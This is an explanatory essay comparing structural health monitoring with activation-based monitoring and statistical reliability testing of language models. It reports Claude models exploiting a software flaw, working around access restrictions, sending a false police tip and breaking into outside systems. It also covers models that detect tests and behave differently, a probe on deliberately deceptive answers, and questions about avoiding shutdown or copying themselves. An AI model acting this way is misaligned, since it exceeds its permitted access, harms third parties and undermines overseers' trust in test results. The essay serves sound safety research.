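# Predicting AI failure from internal state: a comparison with structural health monitoring

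## How engineers monitor structures and how researchers monitor language models

*Structural health monitoring* (Cawley, 2018) describes three strategies for deciding when to repair a machine. The first is to run it until it breaks. This gives the longest stretch between shutdowns and is sensible in a plant with many similar machines, where one breakdown injures nobody and barely reduces production. The second is to replace parts by age, at intervals shorter than the expected time to failure. Most of the work then happens on planned dates, but where wear is hard to predict, the average part may last two or three times as long as the shortest-lived one. Replacing parts early enough to prevent nearly every failure therefore means discarding parts with half or more of their life left. The third strategy, condition-based maintenance, is to measure the machine's condition while it runs and act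 on the readings. This avoids most of that waste, provided the measurements are reliable.

Replacement by age relies on a track record, meaning the observed behavior of a system, or others like it, in tests and in service. Condition-based maintenance relies on internal state, meaning quantities measured inside the working system, such as the strain in a girder or the vibration of a bearing. Engineers can estimate the average life of a gearbox from the service histories of a thousand gearboxes, and they can use a rising vibration level to assess a particular one. Internal readings help only if at least one of them is a leading indicator, meaning that it changes before the failure it predicts.

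Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, face a similar choice. So far they have judged models mostly by track record, using benchmark scores and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, gives several reasons for distrusting that record. Test questions leak into training data. Two models can produce identical outputs through different computations, one of them brittle. A model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently. And if a developer updates a model after release, the old results describe a version no longer in use. Engineers face a version of the last problem because structures age, but a structure doesn't behave differently because it is being inspected.

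### From damage to decision on a structure

Structural health monitoring uses permanently installed sensors to detect damage in a structure while it stays in use. Ordinary inspection uses removable instruments, often during a shutdown, and a technician usually interprets each reading on its own.

In structural health monitoring, "damage" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. Worden, Farrar, Manson and Park, in their 2007 paper on the field's fundamental axioms, distinguished between defects, damage and faults. Every material contains defects, damage leaves a structure working but below its best, and a fault makes its performance unacceptable. Monitoring is worthwhile when damage occurs well before the fault and sensors can detect it in that interval.

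Engineers at Los Alamos National Laboratory describe structural health monitoring as a *statistical pattern recognition paradigm*. For a steel bridge girder, an engineer first decides which damage to look for, such as a fatigue crack, and identifies the bridge's operating conditions and the limits on collecting data there. The engineer then chooses the type, number and location of the sensors, and decides whether to record the girder's response to wind and traffic or to a known input that the system applies. How often the sensors need to record depends on the fault. Cawley points out that a faulty bearing vibrates abnormally for as long as the fault exists, so occasional readings will catch it, but a crack emits sound only when it grows, so sensors that record this sound must run continuously.

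Raw vibration records are of little use by themselves, so the engineer extracts a feature, a quantity that changes when the structure is damaged. A crack makes the girder locally more flexible, which lowers its resonance frequency. If the crack faces rub together, the vibration also dies away faster. According to *The Past, Present and Future of Structural Health Monitoring* (Farrar, Dervilis and Worden, 2025), vibration-based monitoring began with the hypothesis that cracks lower resonance frequency by reducing stiffness.

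The engineer then corrects the feature as far as possible for temperature, traffic and other changes unrelated to damage, and compares it with a baseline taken when the structure was known to be healthy. Finally, someone decides whether the difference is large enough to act on. A false alarm causes needless closure and erodes trust in the system, while a missed crack endangers people. Many algorithms let the engineer choose at the outset to weight one error more heavily than the other.

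The comparison step rests on four of the 2007 axioms, which UC San Diego reproduces in full on the website of its monitoring group:

- Assessing damage requires a comparison between two states of the system.
- Sensors cannot measure damage. They measure a response, and it takes feature extraction and statistical classification to turn the response into information about damage.
- An algorithm can find the existence and location of damage without labelled examples of damage, but identifying its type and severity generally requires such examples.
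- Without intelligent feature extraction, a measurement that is more sensitive to damage is also more sensitive to changing operating and environmental conditions.

The last of these causes much of the trouble in practice. Cawley calculated that a crack through 1% of the cross-section at the root of a cantilever beam lowers its first resonance frequency by about 0.1%. For a beam that vibrates at 5 hertz, that is a shift of 0.005 hertz, and other effects easily produce a shift that large. The same crack nearer the free end of the beam would change the frequency even less.

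The axiom about labelled examples matters in practice because damaged structures are rare. Farrar and colleagues explain that engineers design valuable structures conservatively, that owners who find damage either retire the structure or repair it (which creates a new healthy state), and that nobody will wreck several aircraft to train an algorithm. Labelled failures are much easier to collect from language models. For *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from each of three models and labelled the few percent that fell into endless repetition. This method works for any failure researchers can provoke, but model developers lack examples of failures nobody has yet seen, just as bridge engineers lack examples of damage.

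Dixit, in *Discussion about the Axioms of Structural Health Monitoring*, calls the requirement to compare two states the most controversial of the axioms. A railway worker can tell by tapping a rail that it is cracked without ever having heard it when it was sound, and a shopper can reject a bad tomato without holding a good one. Dixit argues that they rely on knowledge, which is different from a baseline. Worden and colleagues had already answered a technical case of this kind by saying that the expected behaviour of an ideal beam is an implicit baseline. Dixit concedes that they may have meant much the same thing and that the wording is at fault. He also keeps the link between sensitivity to damage and sensitivity to conditions, and drops only the clause about feature extraction.

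The disagreement may be largely about words, but both sides have counterparts in AI. A researcher can compare a model with its own earlier version, which is a two-state comparison in the strict sense, or apply a classifier trained on labelled examples to a single model, which is closer to the railway worker listening with a trained ear.

### What there is to measure inside a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model first converts each token of the input into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a second step transforms the vector at each position separately, and the layer adds both results to the vector it received. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,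 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

An activation is the vector that a layer computes for a token. The model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each residual-stream vector holds 4,096 numbers. A 500-token response therefore produces 16,000 activations, or about 65 million numbers. A researcher with access to the model's internals can record all of them exactly but has to work out which ones to examine, whereas a bridge engineer has to pay for every sensor and never has enough.

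Attention reaches only backwards, so the activation at any position depends only on the text up to that point. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore records activations at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole question but has not started its answer. If something in those activations differs between answers that will go wrong and answers that will not, it is a candidate leading indicator.

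The usual tool for finding such a difference is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

s = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w the vector of weights, b the constant and s the score. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and training produces w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For the activation h = (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score is about 0.82. For h = (0.2, 0.8), the sum is 0.4 − 0.8 − 1 = −1.4, and the score is about 0.20. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as the activation moves in that direction.

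Real probes do the same with thousands of numbers. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes while a model is in use. It reports a probe trained on the small model GPT-2 to recognise toxic comments. The probe gave a friendly remark about a recipe a score of 0.025 and an insult a score of 0.991, and the software stopped the request containing the insult after a single token.

Training adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels on a set of examples, but with this many weights a match proves very little. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used 100 examples with 8,192 numbers per activation, so a perfect fit was possible even if the activations contained no real signal. The paper therefore measured accuracy only on examples kept out of training, then repeated the whole procedure 200 times for each layer with randomly shuffled labels. Accuracy on the real labels had to beat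 accuracy on the shuffled ones.

### Turning scores into alarms

An activation monitor is a probe that raises an alarm when its score reaches or exceeds a set threshold. Researchers judge the monitor by comparing its alarms with what happened. The table shows nine invented responses, four of which fail, and uses a threshold of 0.8. The onset is the token at which the failure begins, such as the first token of a repetition loop.

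| Response | Outcome | Highest score | Onset (token) | First alarm (token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | 0.95 | 300 | 220 |
| B | fails | 0.90 | 500 | 540 |
| C | fails | 0.85 | 200 | 150 |
| D | fails | 0.55 | 350 | none |
| E | healthy | 0.82 | – | 410 |
| F | healthy | 0.60 | – | none |
| G | healthy | 0.40 | – | none |
| H | healthy | 0.30 | – | none |
| I | healthy | 0.10 | – | none |

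The detection rate is the share of failing cases that trigger an alarm, here three of four, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that trigger one, here one of five, or 20%.

Both rates depend on the alarm unit, the amount of output that a single alarm covers, which in this table is a whole response. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of tokens, independently of each other, would raise a false alarm on more than 99% of healthy 500-token responses. A rate therefore means little without its unit, which also determines how much work the alarms take to handle.

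AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random failing case above a random healthy one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. The four failing and five healthy responses in the table form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The monitor scores A, B and C above all five healthy responses and D above three, so it ranks 18 of the 20 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.90.

AUROC is appealing because it needs no threshold, but it therefore doesn't show how a monitor performs at the one threshold its operator uses. Raising the threshold to 0.88 removes the false alarm on E but also the correct alarm on C, so the detection rate falls to 50% while the AUROC stays at 0.90. The gap between AUROC and performance at a given threshold can be large in real systems. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor on language-model agents that reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one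 data set. With a threshold chosen to keep false alarms within 5%, it caught only 64% of the cases it was meant to catch, short of the 80% the study required.

Lead time is the interval between the first alarm and the onset. Response A has a lead time of 80 tokens and C has one of 50. The alarm on B came 40 tokens after the onset, so its lead time is −40. (De Negri and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their negative values mean early alarms.) AUROC does not measure lead time either. If the alarms on A and C had come 100 tokens after the onset, with the same highest scores, every rate calculated above would be unchanged, even though every alarm would have come too late to serve as a warning.

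De Negri and colleagues separate three tasks that a single score can be used for. Response classification means judging whether the finished text failed, which is enough for an audit or for withholding a bad answer before anyone reads it. Failure detection means judging, at each token, whether a failure is already under way, so that the software can cut a repetition loop short. Early warning means judging whether a failure is about to begin, which they define as the current token lying within the 256 tokens before the onset. Only early warning leaves time to stop or steer the model before the failure starts, and their experiments show that a monitor can do well at detection but poorly at early warning.

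Researchers base the alarm threshold on how people use monitors. They set a limit on false alarms, such as 5% of healthy responses, and find the lowest threshold that stays within it on one set of data. They then keep that threshold when they test on another set, because choosing it on the test data would make the monitor look better than it is. They also compare the share of alarms that come before the onset of failure with the share for alarms raised at random, since a random alarm will sometimes precede a failure by chance.

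Lead time depends on where one places the onset, and the two fields tend to place it differently. A bridge monitor detects a crack only after it has formed, so it gives no warning if the onset is the start of the crack. If the onset is the moment the girder breaks, the same alarm may be years early. De Negri and colleagues put the onset at the first token of the first loop, before any repetition is visible in the text, and acknowledge that a later onset would make every alarm look earlier.

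### A physical law and a learned correlation

Physical laws relate strain, the fractional stretch of a material, to fracture. Within the elastic range, stress equals strain multiplied by the material's stiffness. For a wide plate under tension with a crack of length 2a, the intensity of stress at the crack tip is K = σ√(πa), where σ is the stress. The plate breaks when K reaches the material's toughness, which laboratories measure on test pieces. A steel plate stretched by one part in a thousand carries a stress of about 200 megapascals (MPa). If its toughness is 70 MPa√m, an engineer can calculate that it will break when the crack is roughly 78 millimetres long, even if no plate of that size has broken before.

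A probe's direction w is a learned correlation, whatever separated the labelled examples. No comparable theory gives the score at which a model must fail or guarantees that the same direction will still work after further training. The direction may not correspond to anything the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the activations down into thousands of simpler components and ranked these twice, by their weight in the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared components reversed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the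 probe reversed about 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%.

This result comes from one probe on one task, and the probe's direction as a whole did influence the answers. A leading indicator also doesn't have to be a cause. Sailors could use a falling barometer to predict a storm even though it didn't cause the storm. But a correlation may stop holding when conditions change, and without a known mechanism, researchers have little basis for predicting when that will happen.

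Structural monitoring relies on statistics as well as physics. Farrar and colleagues report that around 2000 the field turned from physical models to statistical pattern recognition, because the models could not account for real joints, unknown loads and changing weather. Many structural monitors now also use decision boundaries learned from data. But engineers still know why a crack lowers a resonance frequency, and that explanation applies to other bridges even when the learned boundary does not.

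## Statistical theory: what a clean record shows and what internal readings can add

Internal readings are worth collecting only if a system's track record leaves something important uncertain. For a system that has never failed, a short calculation shows how much uncertainty remains.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction p of its uses, and that a tester tries it on n prompts drawn independently from those uses. Each trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester sees no failures and wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to take the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

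(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

After n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 10,000 tests, that is 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, a rate within that bound could mean up to 30,000 failures daily. The true number may be zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to distinguish zero from 30,000. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300 million clean tests, and a single failure among them would raise it by more than half, to about 4.7/n.

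The same arithmetic applies to monitors. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent healthy cases to set a threshold with 95% confidence that at most 5% of healthy cases will raise an alarm, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the operator needs about 3,000. Healthy cases are plentiful, so these numbers are much easier to reach than 300 million tests.

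### Reliability targets beyond the reach of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. The best-known requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That figure is for a single system, and an aircraft has many.

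They then asked what a failure-free test tells an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and the software has run for t₀ hours without one, the probability that it survives another t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion clean hours requires a billion hours of failure-free observation, or about 114,000 years. An observer with a favourable prior opinion needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that opinion. In one of their examples, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million-hour figure before testing begins.

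Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by calculating how long the tests would take. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years but yield only one failure, too few for a good estimate. The cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

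Fixing faults as they appear takes too long to close the gap. Butler and Finelli took the error histories of six programs, assumed that each would keep improving at the same rate, and calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Faults that often cause errors are found early, and those that remain take much longer to find because they rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

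The argument has since become part of official guidance. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508-7, part of an international safety standard, acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

Developers can test language models faster than flight computers because they can run thousands of identical copies in parallel and most answers take seconds. Butler and Finelli found that fast testing helps a great deal when real use is slow. For example, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing at a tenth of a second per input. Fast testing helps less with a popular chatbot, which may receive more prompts in a day than its developer ever tested.

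Someone also has to judge the answers, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than producing them. If an automated grader recognises a fraction d of real failures, the chance of a record that looks clean is (1 − dp)^n, and the bound becomes 3/(dn). A grader that misses half the failures therefore doubles the bound, to 6 failures in 10,000 after 10,000 apparently clean tests.

### Drift, updates and late discovery

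The 3/n bound depends on the tests resembling later use. Suppose a model never fails on ordinary questions but fails on 1% of long tasks that involve several tools. If such tasks make up 1 in 1,000 prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts will contain about ten of them, and there is a 90% chance that all ten go well. Now suppose customers find the model useful for such work, and these tasks grow to a tenth of all use. Although the model hasn't changed, its failure rate rises to 1 in 1,000, which is 100,000 failures a day and more than three times the upper bound calculated from the test.

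Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in. The same operating system may be far more reliable at one site than another, and they knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so a tester could not convert a result from one environment to another. Bridge engineers can generalize more easily because a beam that holds 40 tonnes will normally hold 30 tonnes at the same spot, so one heavy test covers a range of lighter loads. Software lacks this continuity. A model that handles a long and difficult prompt may still fail on a short one, and there is usually no single quantity, like weight, that a tester can increase to cover less demanding cases.

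Strictly speaking, an updated model starts again at n = 0. In practice, anyone would count some of the old record towards a lightly adjusted model, but it is unclear how much should count. Littlewood and Strigini considered this question for conventional software and found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They also pointed out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. The only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. The problem is at least as bad for AI, because retraining can change a model's behaviour well away from the fault it was meant to correct.

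A record can also miss past failures, because they enter it only when somebody notices them, which can take months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described actions that Claude models had taken on real computer systems. In some cases a model had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and in others it had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

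In one case, the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. The tip mentioned a sighting of someone "matching the description", though the page gave no description.

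The model sent the tip on 18 July. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". For 81 days, anyone who checked the record would have counted that run as clean. At 100 million uses a day, the same delay in ordinary service would leave 8.1 billion uses whose results nobody could yet confirm.

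A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had described a longer delay. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems, and found three. In August it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found the same four serious cases and no others.

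These delays are a reason for faster monitoring, but not necessarily for reading activations. The model wrote the false tip in plain English, and a program that checked each form before submission could have stopped it.

### Forecasting failures from behavioural samples

A track record has a great advantage over any sensor because it measures failure itself. A probe score is a proxy, and researchers can learn how well it predicts failure only by comparing it with observed failures. A track record also requires no theory of why a system fails, so the same calculation works for a gearbox and a chatbot. It remains valid even if the accepted explanation of their failures turns out to be wrong.

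For modest targets, a clean record may be enough. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British guideline that safety-critical software in nuclear plants should never be credited with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support that figure, and testing on that scale is feasible for many systems.

Testers can learn still more from a record by extrapolating from it. The 3/n bound treats every clean trial alike, although some were much closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer on one attempt may get a harmful one once in a thousand attempts. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers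 to the same prompt or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

Most of the danger often lies in the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. These probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, so a tester can predict failure rates higher than any seen in testing. In an invented case with 1,000 test prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−5, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. The exponent, ignoring its sign, has shrunk from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have an exponent of 1.8, or a 1.6% chance of failure, and the worst in 100,000 will have an exponent of 1.08, or about an 8% chance.

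The real method fits a line to more than two points. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. It then fits

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst of any larger number of prompts, and reversing the conversion gives its probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale.

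In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 prompts for each, asking how to make it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

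But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. These large ratios concern very small probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Small probabilities still matter when many people try. If each of 10,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

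Most of these tests used the probability of a single fixed answer. In a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst prompt fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the time the method correctly predicted whether that prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

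Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their average error in estimating the worst probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

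The largest simulated deployments were a thousand times the size of the test set. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million daily uses means extending the line by a factor of 100,000. The test prompts and the simulated deployments also came from the same source, so the method doesn't account for drift. It also can't forecast a failure that depends on a trigger missing from the test prompts, such as a secret phrase, because the scores wouldn't reflect it. The 3/n bound has these last two weaknesses as well, but it doesn't depend on a line staying straight far beyond the data.

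Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in service, as a measure of how close the model is to an unwanted behaviour. A rise in that probability would give developers some early warning from the model's outputs alone. An activation monitor has to improve on that warning.

### The information ceiling

There is a simple argument that activations can't add anything. Gao sets it out as a proposition in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. Let O be everything an observer can see when making a prediction, such as the full prompt and any text produced so far. Let A be an activation, and let Y be whether a failure follows. The model is a fixed program that computes A from O, so A = f(O). Then

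I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about Y when O is already known. It is zero because O determines A. Any rule that predicts failure from activations can also predict it from text, by first running the model on the text to obtain the activations. The best possible text-based predictor is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe.

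The words "best possible" matter here because information can be present but hard to extract. For example, writing 2,021 as 43 times 47 adds no information, since the factors follow from the number itself, but it makes it much easier for a person to tell whether 2,021 is prime. Activations help in the same way, because the model has already done a lot of computation on the text and a probe can use the results without repeating it.

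This can reduce the computation needed for prediction. The model computes its activations anyway, and Gao found that copying them from one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time. A second language model that reads the same text has to do all of its own processing.

A probe may also need fewer labelled examples than a classifier that starts from raw words. The classifier has to learn from its examples that two differently worded requests mean the same thing, whereas the activations may already place them close together. This matters most for rare failures, which have few examples. Gao cautions that a better score for the probe does not show that it needs fewer examples. Showing that would take a comparison at several training set sizes, or one in which both methods had the same resources.

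In practice, the gain from using activations varies a lot. On the data set where Gao's monitor caught 64% of cases, a word-based classifier without activations caught 38%. But in a test on agents that had read planted instructions, activations did not improve detection.

The ceiling also disappears when the observer lacks part of the input. A company that logs only its customers' messages may not see the system prompt or the documents the model retrieved. Those affect the activations, so a probe can detect information missing from the log. Gao asks researchers to declare any such omission, because otherwise a probe may seem to have detected a hidden intention when it has only detected the contents of a document that the comparison method never received.

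The proposition also assumes a fixed model, so it does not apply when the question is which version of a model is running. If one of two versions has picked up a harmful habit during training, the two compute different activations from the same prompt, and the prompt alone cannot show which is running. A then depends on the model's weights as well as on O, so it can carry information about the weights that the text lacks. Researchers face this problem when they monitor a model during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Even then, a probe should be compared with a set of test questions put to both versions, because the answers also depend on the weights.

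The owner of a beam always lacks part of the input, because crack growth depends on weld flaws, corrosion, and overloaded lorries that nobody weighed. The owner has drawings, inspection reports and perhaps a traffic count, but two beams with identical files can be in very different condition. Suppose 1 in 100 beams with a given file has a serious crack, and a sensor detects 90% of such cracks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. An alarm raises the probability of a crack from 1% to about 15%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.1%. Further study of the file could not distinguish the cracked beams from the sound ones, because their files are the same.

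Even a perfect record of the loads would not be enough to predict whether a steel plate will break. The loads give the stress on the plate, but fracture also depends on the length of its crack, and the owner has to examine the plate to measure it.

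## Trials and service records of structural and machine monitoring

Sensors have more to offer on a structure than on a model, because engineers cannot find a crack in a beam from its records, while a model's whole input is on record. Engineers have nevertheless been slow to put structural sensors into practice. Cawley counted about 17,000 papers on structural health monitoring in the decade to 2017, but only a small number of routine industrial uses. By contrast, monitoring of rotating machines, which began in earnest in the 1930s, is standard practice in many industries.

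### Offshore platforms

In the 1970s, researchers tried to judge the condition of oil platforms in the North Sea and the Gulf of Mexico from how the platforms vibrated in the waves. A platform's resonance frequencies depend on the whole structure, so a few sensors above the waterline should in principle detect damage far below it.

The frequencies often changed for reasons other than damage, such as marine growth adding mass to the structure or loads changing on deck. Different kinds of damage could also produce the same frequency changes, so engineers couldn't tell where the damage was even when it had caused the shift. According to Cawley, the oil industry abandoned the technology in the mid-1980s.

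A short calculation explains the difficulty. For a simple vibrating system with stiffness k and mass m, the resonance frequency is

f = (1/2π) √(k/m)

A small change in either quantity therefore changes the frequency by half as much, in proportion:

Δf/f ≈ ½ (Δk/k − Δm/m)

A 0.2% loss of stiffness or a 0.2% gain in mass would therefore cause the same 0.1% drop in frequency that Cawley calculated for a small crack in a cantilever. If 10,000 tonnes of a platform move in its first mode of vibration, 20 tonnes of mussels or drilling pipe would lower the frequency as much as the crack, and unloading 20 tonnes would hide a real crack by cancelling the drop it caused.

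The engineers needed either to know the platform's mass to within a fraction of a percent at every reading or to find a feature that responds to cracks but not to mass. Better accelerometers would not have helped, because they would also have measured the effect of the mussels more precisely.

Low-frequency vibration can reveal large changes, such as a seized bearing or a river washing away the ground around a bridge pier, but local damage has to be severe before it shows. On a bridge over the Rio Grande, for example, sensors across the whole deck did not reliably locate a cut in a girder until the cut reached half the girder's depth. Cawley knew of one working system that used low-frequency vibration to look for local damage. It was on NASA's space shuttle, where the heat shield made ordinary inspection difficult.

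Adding sensors does not solve the problem either. Cawley cites a survey of 31 Chinese bridges instrumented since 2008, with an average of about 250 sensors each. The purpose of the measurements was not always clear. The design lead of one major Asian bridge admitted that his team saved terabytes of data a day because they did not know which information to keep. Engineers in China still look for local damage by eye, or place a local sensor where a visual inspection has already found something.

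### Machines, pipes and cables

Cawley writes that false calls "bedevilled" some early machine monitoring systems, and that engineers overcame them over several decades. Engineers originally treated a machine as faulty if it vibrated more than usual, and in 1939 an engineer called Rathbone published severity levels for this purpose. Frequency analysis later made the diagnosis more specific. A damaged spot on a gear produces a knock every time another gear passes over it, so an engineer who knows the shaft speed can calculate the frequency of the knocking in advance and look for it there. Noise at other frequencies then matters much less.

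Monitoring first succeeded on machines that ran at constant speed under a roughly constant load. A few sensors cover a whole machine, and thousands of similar machines provide statistics on how readings relate to remaining life. Cawley cites Farrar and Worden, who credit the success to stable conditions, well-defined damage at known locations, large databases that include damaged machines, an established link between damage and the measured features, and a clear financial return.

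Guided-wave monitoring uses a ring of transducers around a pipe to send a twisting wave along the wall. Any change in the wall's cross-section reflects part of the wave. One ring can inspect more than 50 metres of pipe, and a single inspection typically detects losses of about 5% or more of the cross-section. Smaller losses are hard to detect because a defect has to reflect about twice as strongly as the background of stray reflections to stand out. These stray reflections are the same in every reading, so averaging doesn't reduce them.

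If the ring stays on the pipe, an engineer can subtract an earlier reading from the current one, and whatever has not changed cancels out. Researchers tested this in a blind trial, taking frequent readings while others introduced defects into a pipe. They used a statistical method to separate growing damage from other sources of variation and could detect losses of about 1% of the cross-section, a fifth of the smallest loss a single inspection can detect, with no false calls. *A Development Strategy for Structural Health Monitoring Applications* (Cawley, 2021) shows the readings for one defect, which began after about 330 measurements and grew to about 1.8% of the section. Correcting for temperature made it detectable much earlier.

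This is some of the best evidence in the field, but it comes from one pipe. By the 3/n rule, 330 healthy readings without a false call allow a false-alarm rate of up to 0.9% per reading, or about three false alarms a year at each location if readings are daily. The true bound is looser because readings taken in the same weather are not independent. Operators have since installed such systems on boiler parts at four British nuclear power stations, after a routine inspection found a large, unexpected defect, and on a South African freight railway to detect broken rails. On aircraft, the method's range falls to about a metre because closely spaced ribs produce so many overlapping reflections.

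Acoustic emission monitoring detects the sound that damage produces. Cawley thinks the method was "grossly oversold" in the 1960s and 1970s, partly because rubbing fasteners make similar sounds. One of its successes is detecting wire breaks in suspension bridge cables. The steel is strong and relatively brittle, so it breaks loudly. The sound travels well along the bundle, and several wires can break before anyone needs to act.

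In each of these successes, the engineers knew what failure they were looking for and could reduce the readings to a few features known to be connected to it. They also measured the same object repeatedly, which let them distinguish a growing fault from a permanent irregularity. Engineers who monitor machines can also learn from a large fleet in which some machines have already failed. Those monitoring offshore platforms had repeated readings, but they had no feature that distinguished a crack from a change of load and no fleet of damaged platforms to learn from.

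Researchers can take repeated readings from a language model, and its identical copies form an enormous fleet. But they are closer to the position of the platform engineers when they try to predict misbehaviour that nobody has yet observed.

### The P-F interval

Detecting a fault is of little use if the part fails before anyone can respond. Reliability-centred maintenance, a planning method that grew out of the airline industry, calls the time available to respond the P-F interval. It runs from P, when a developing fault becomes detectable (a "potential failure"), to F, when the part can no longer do its job (a "functional failure"). If failure is defined as starting at F, the P-F interval is the longest lead time a monitor can achieve.

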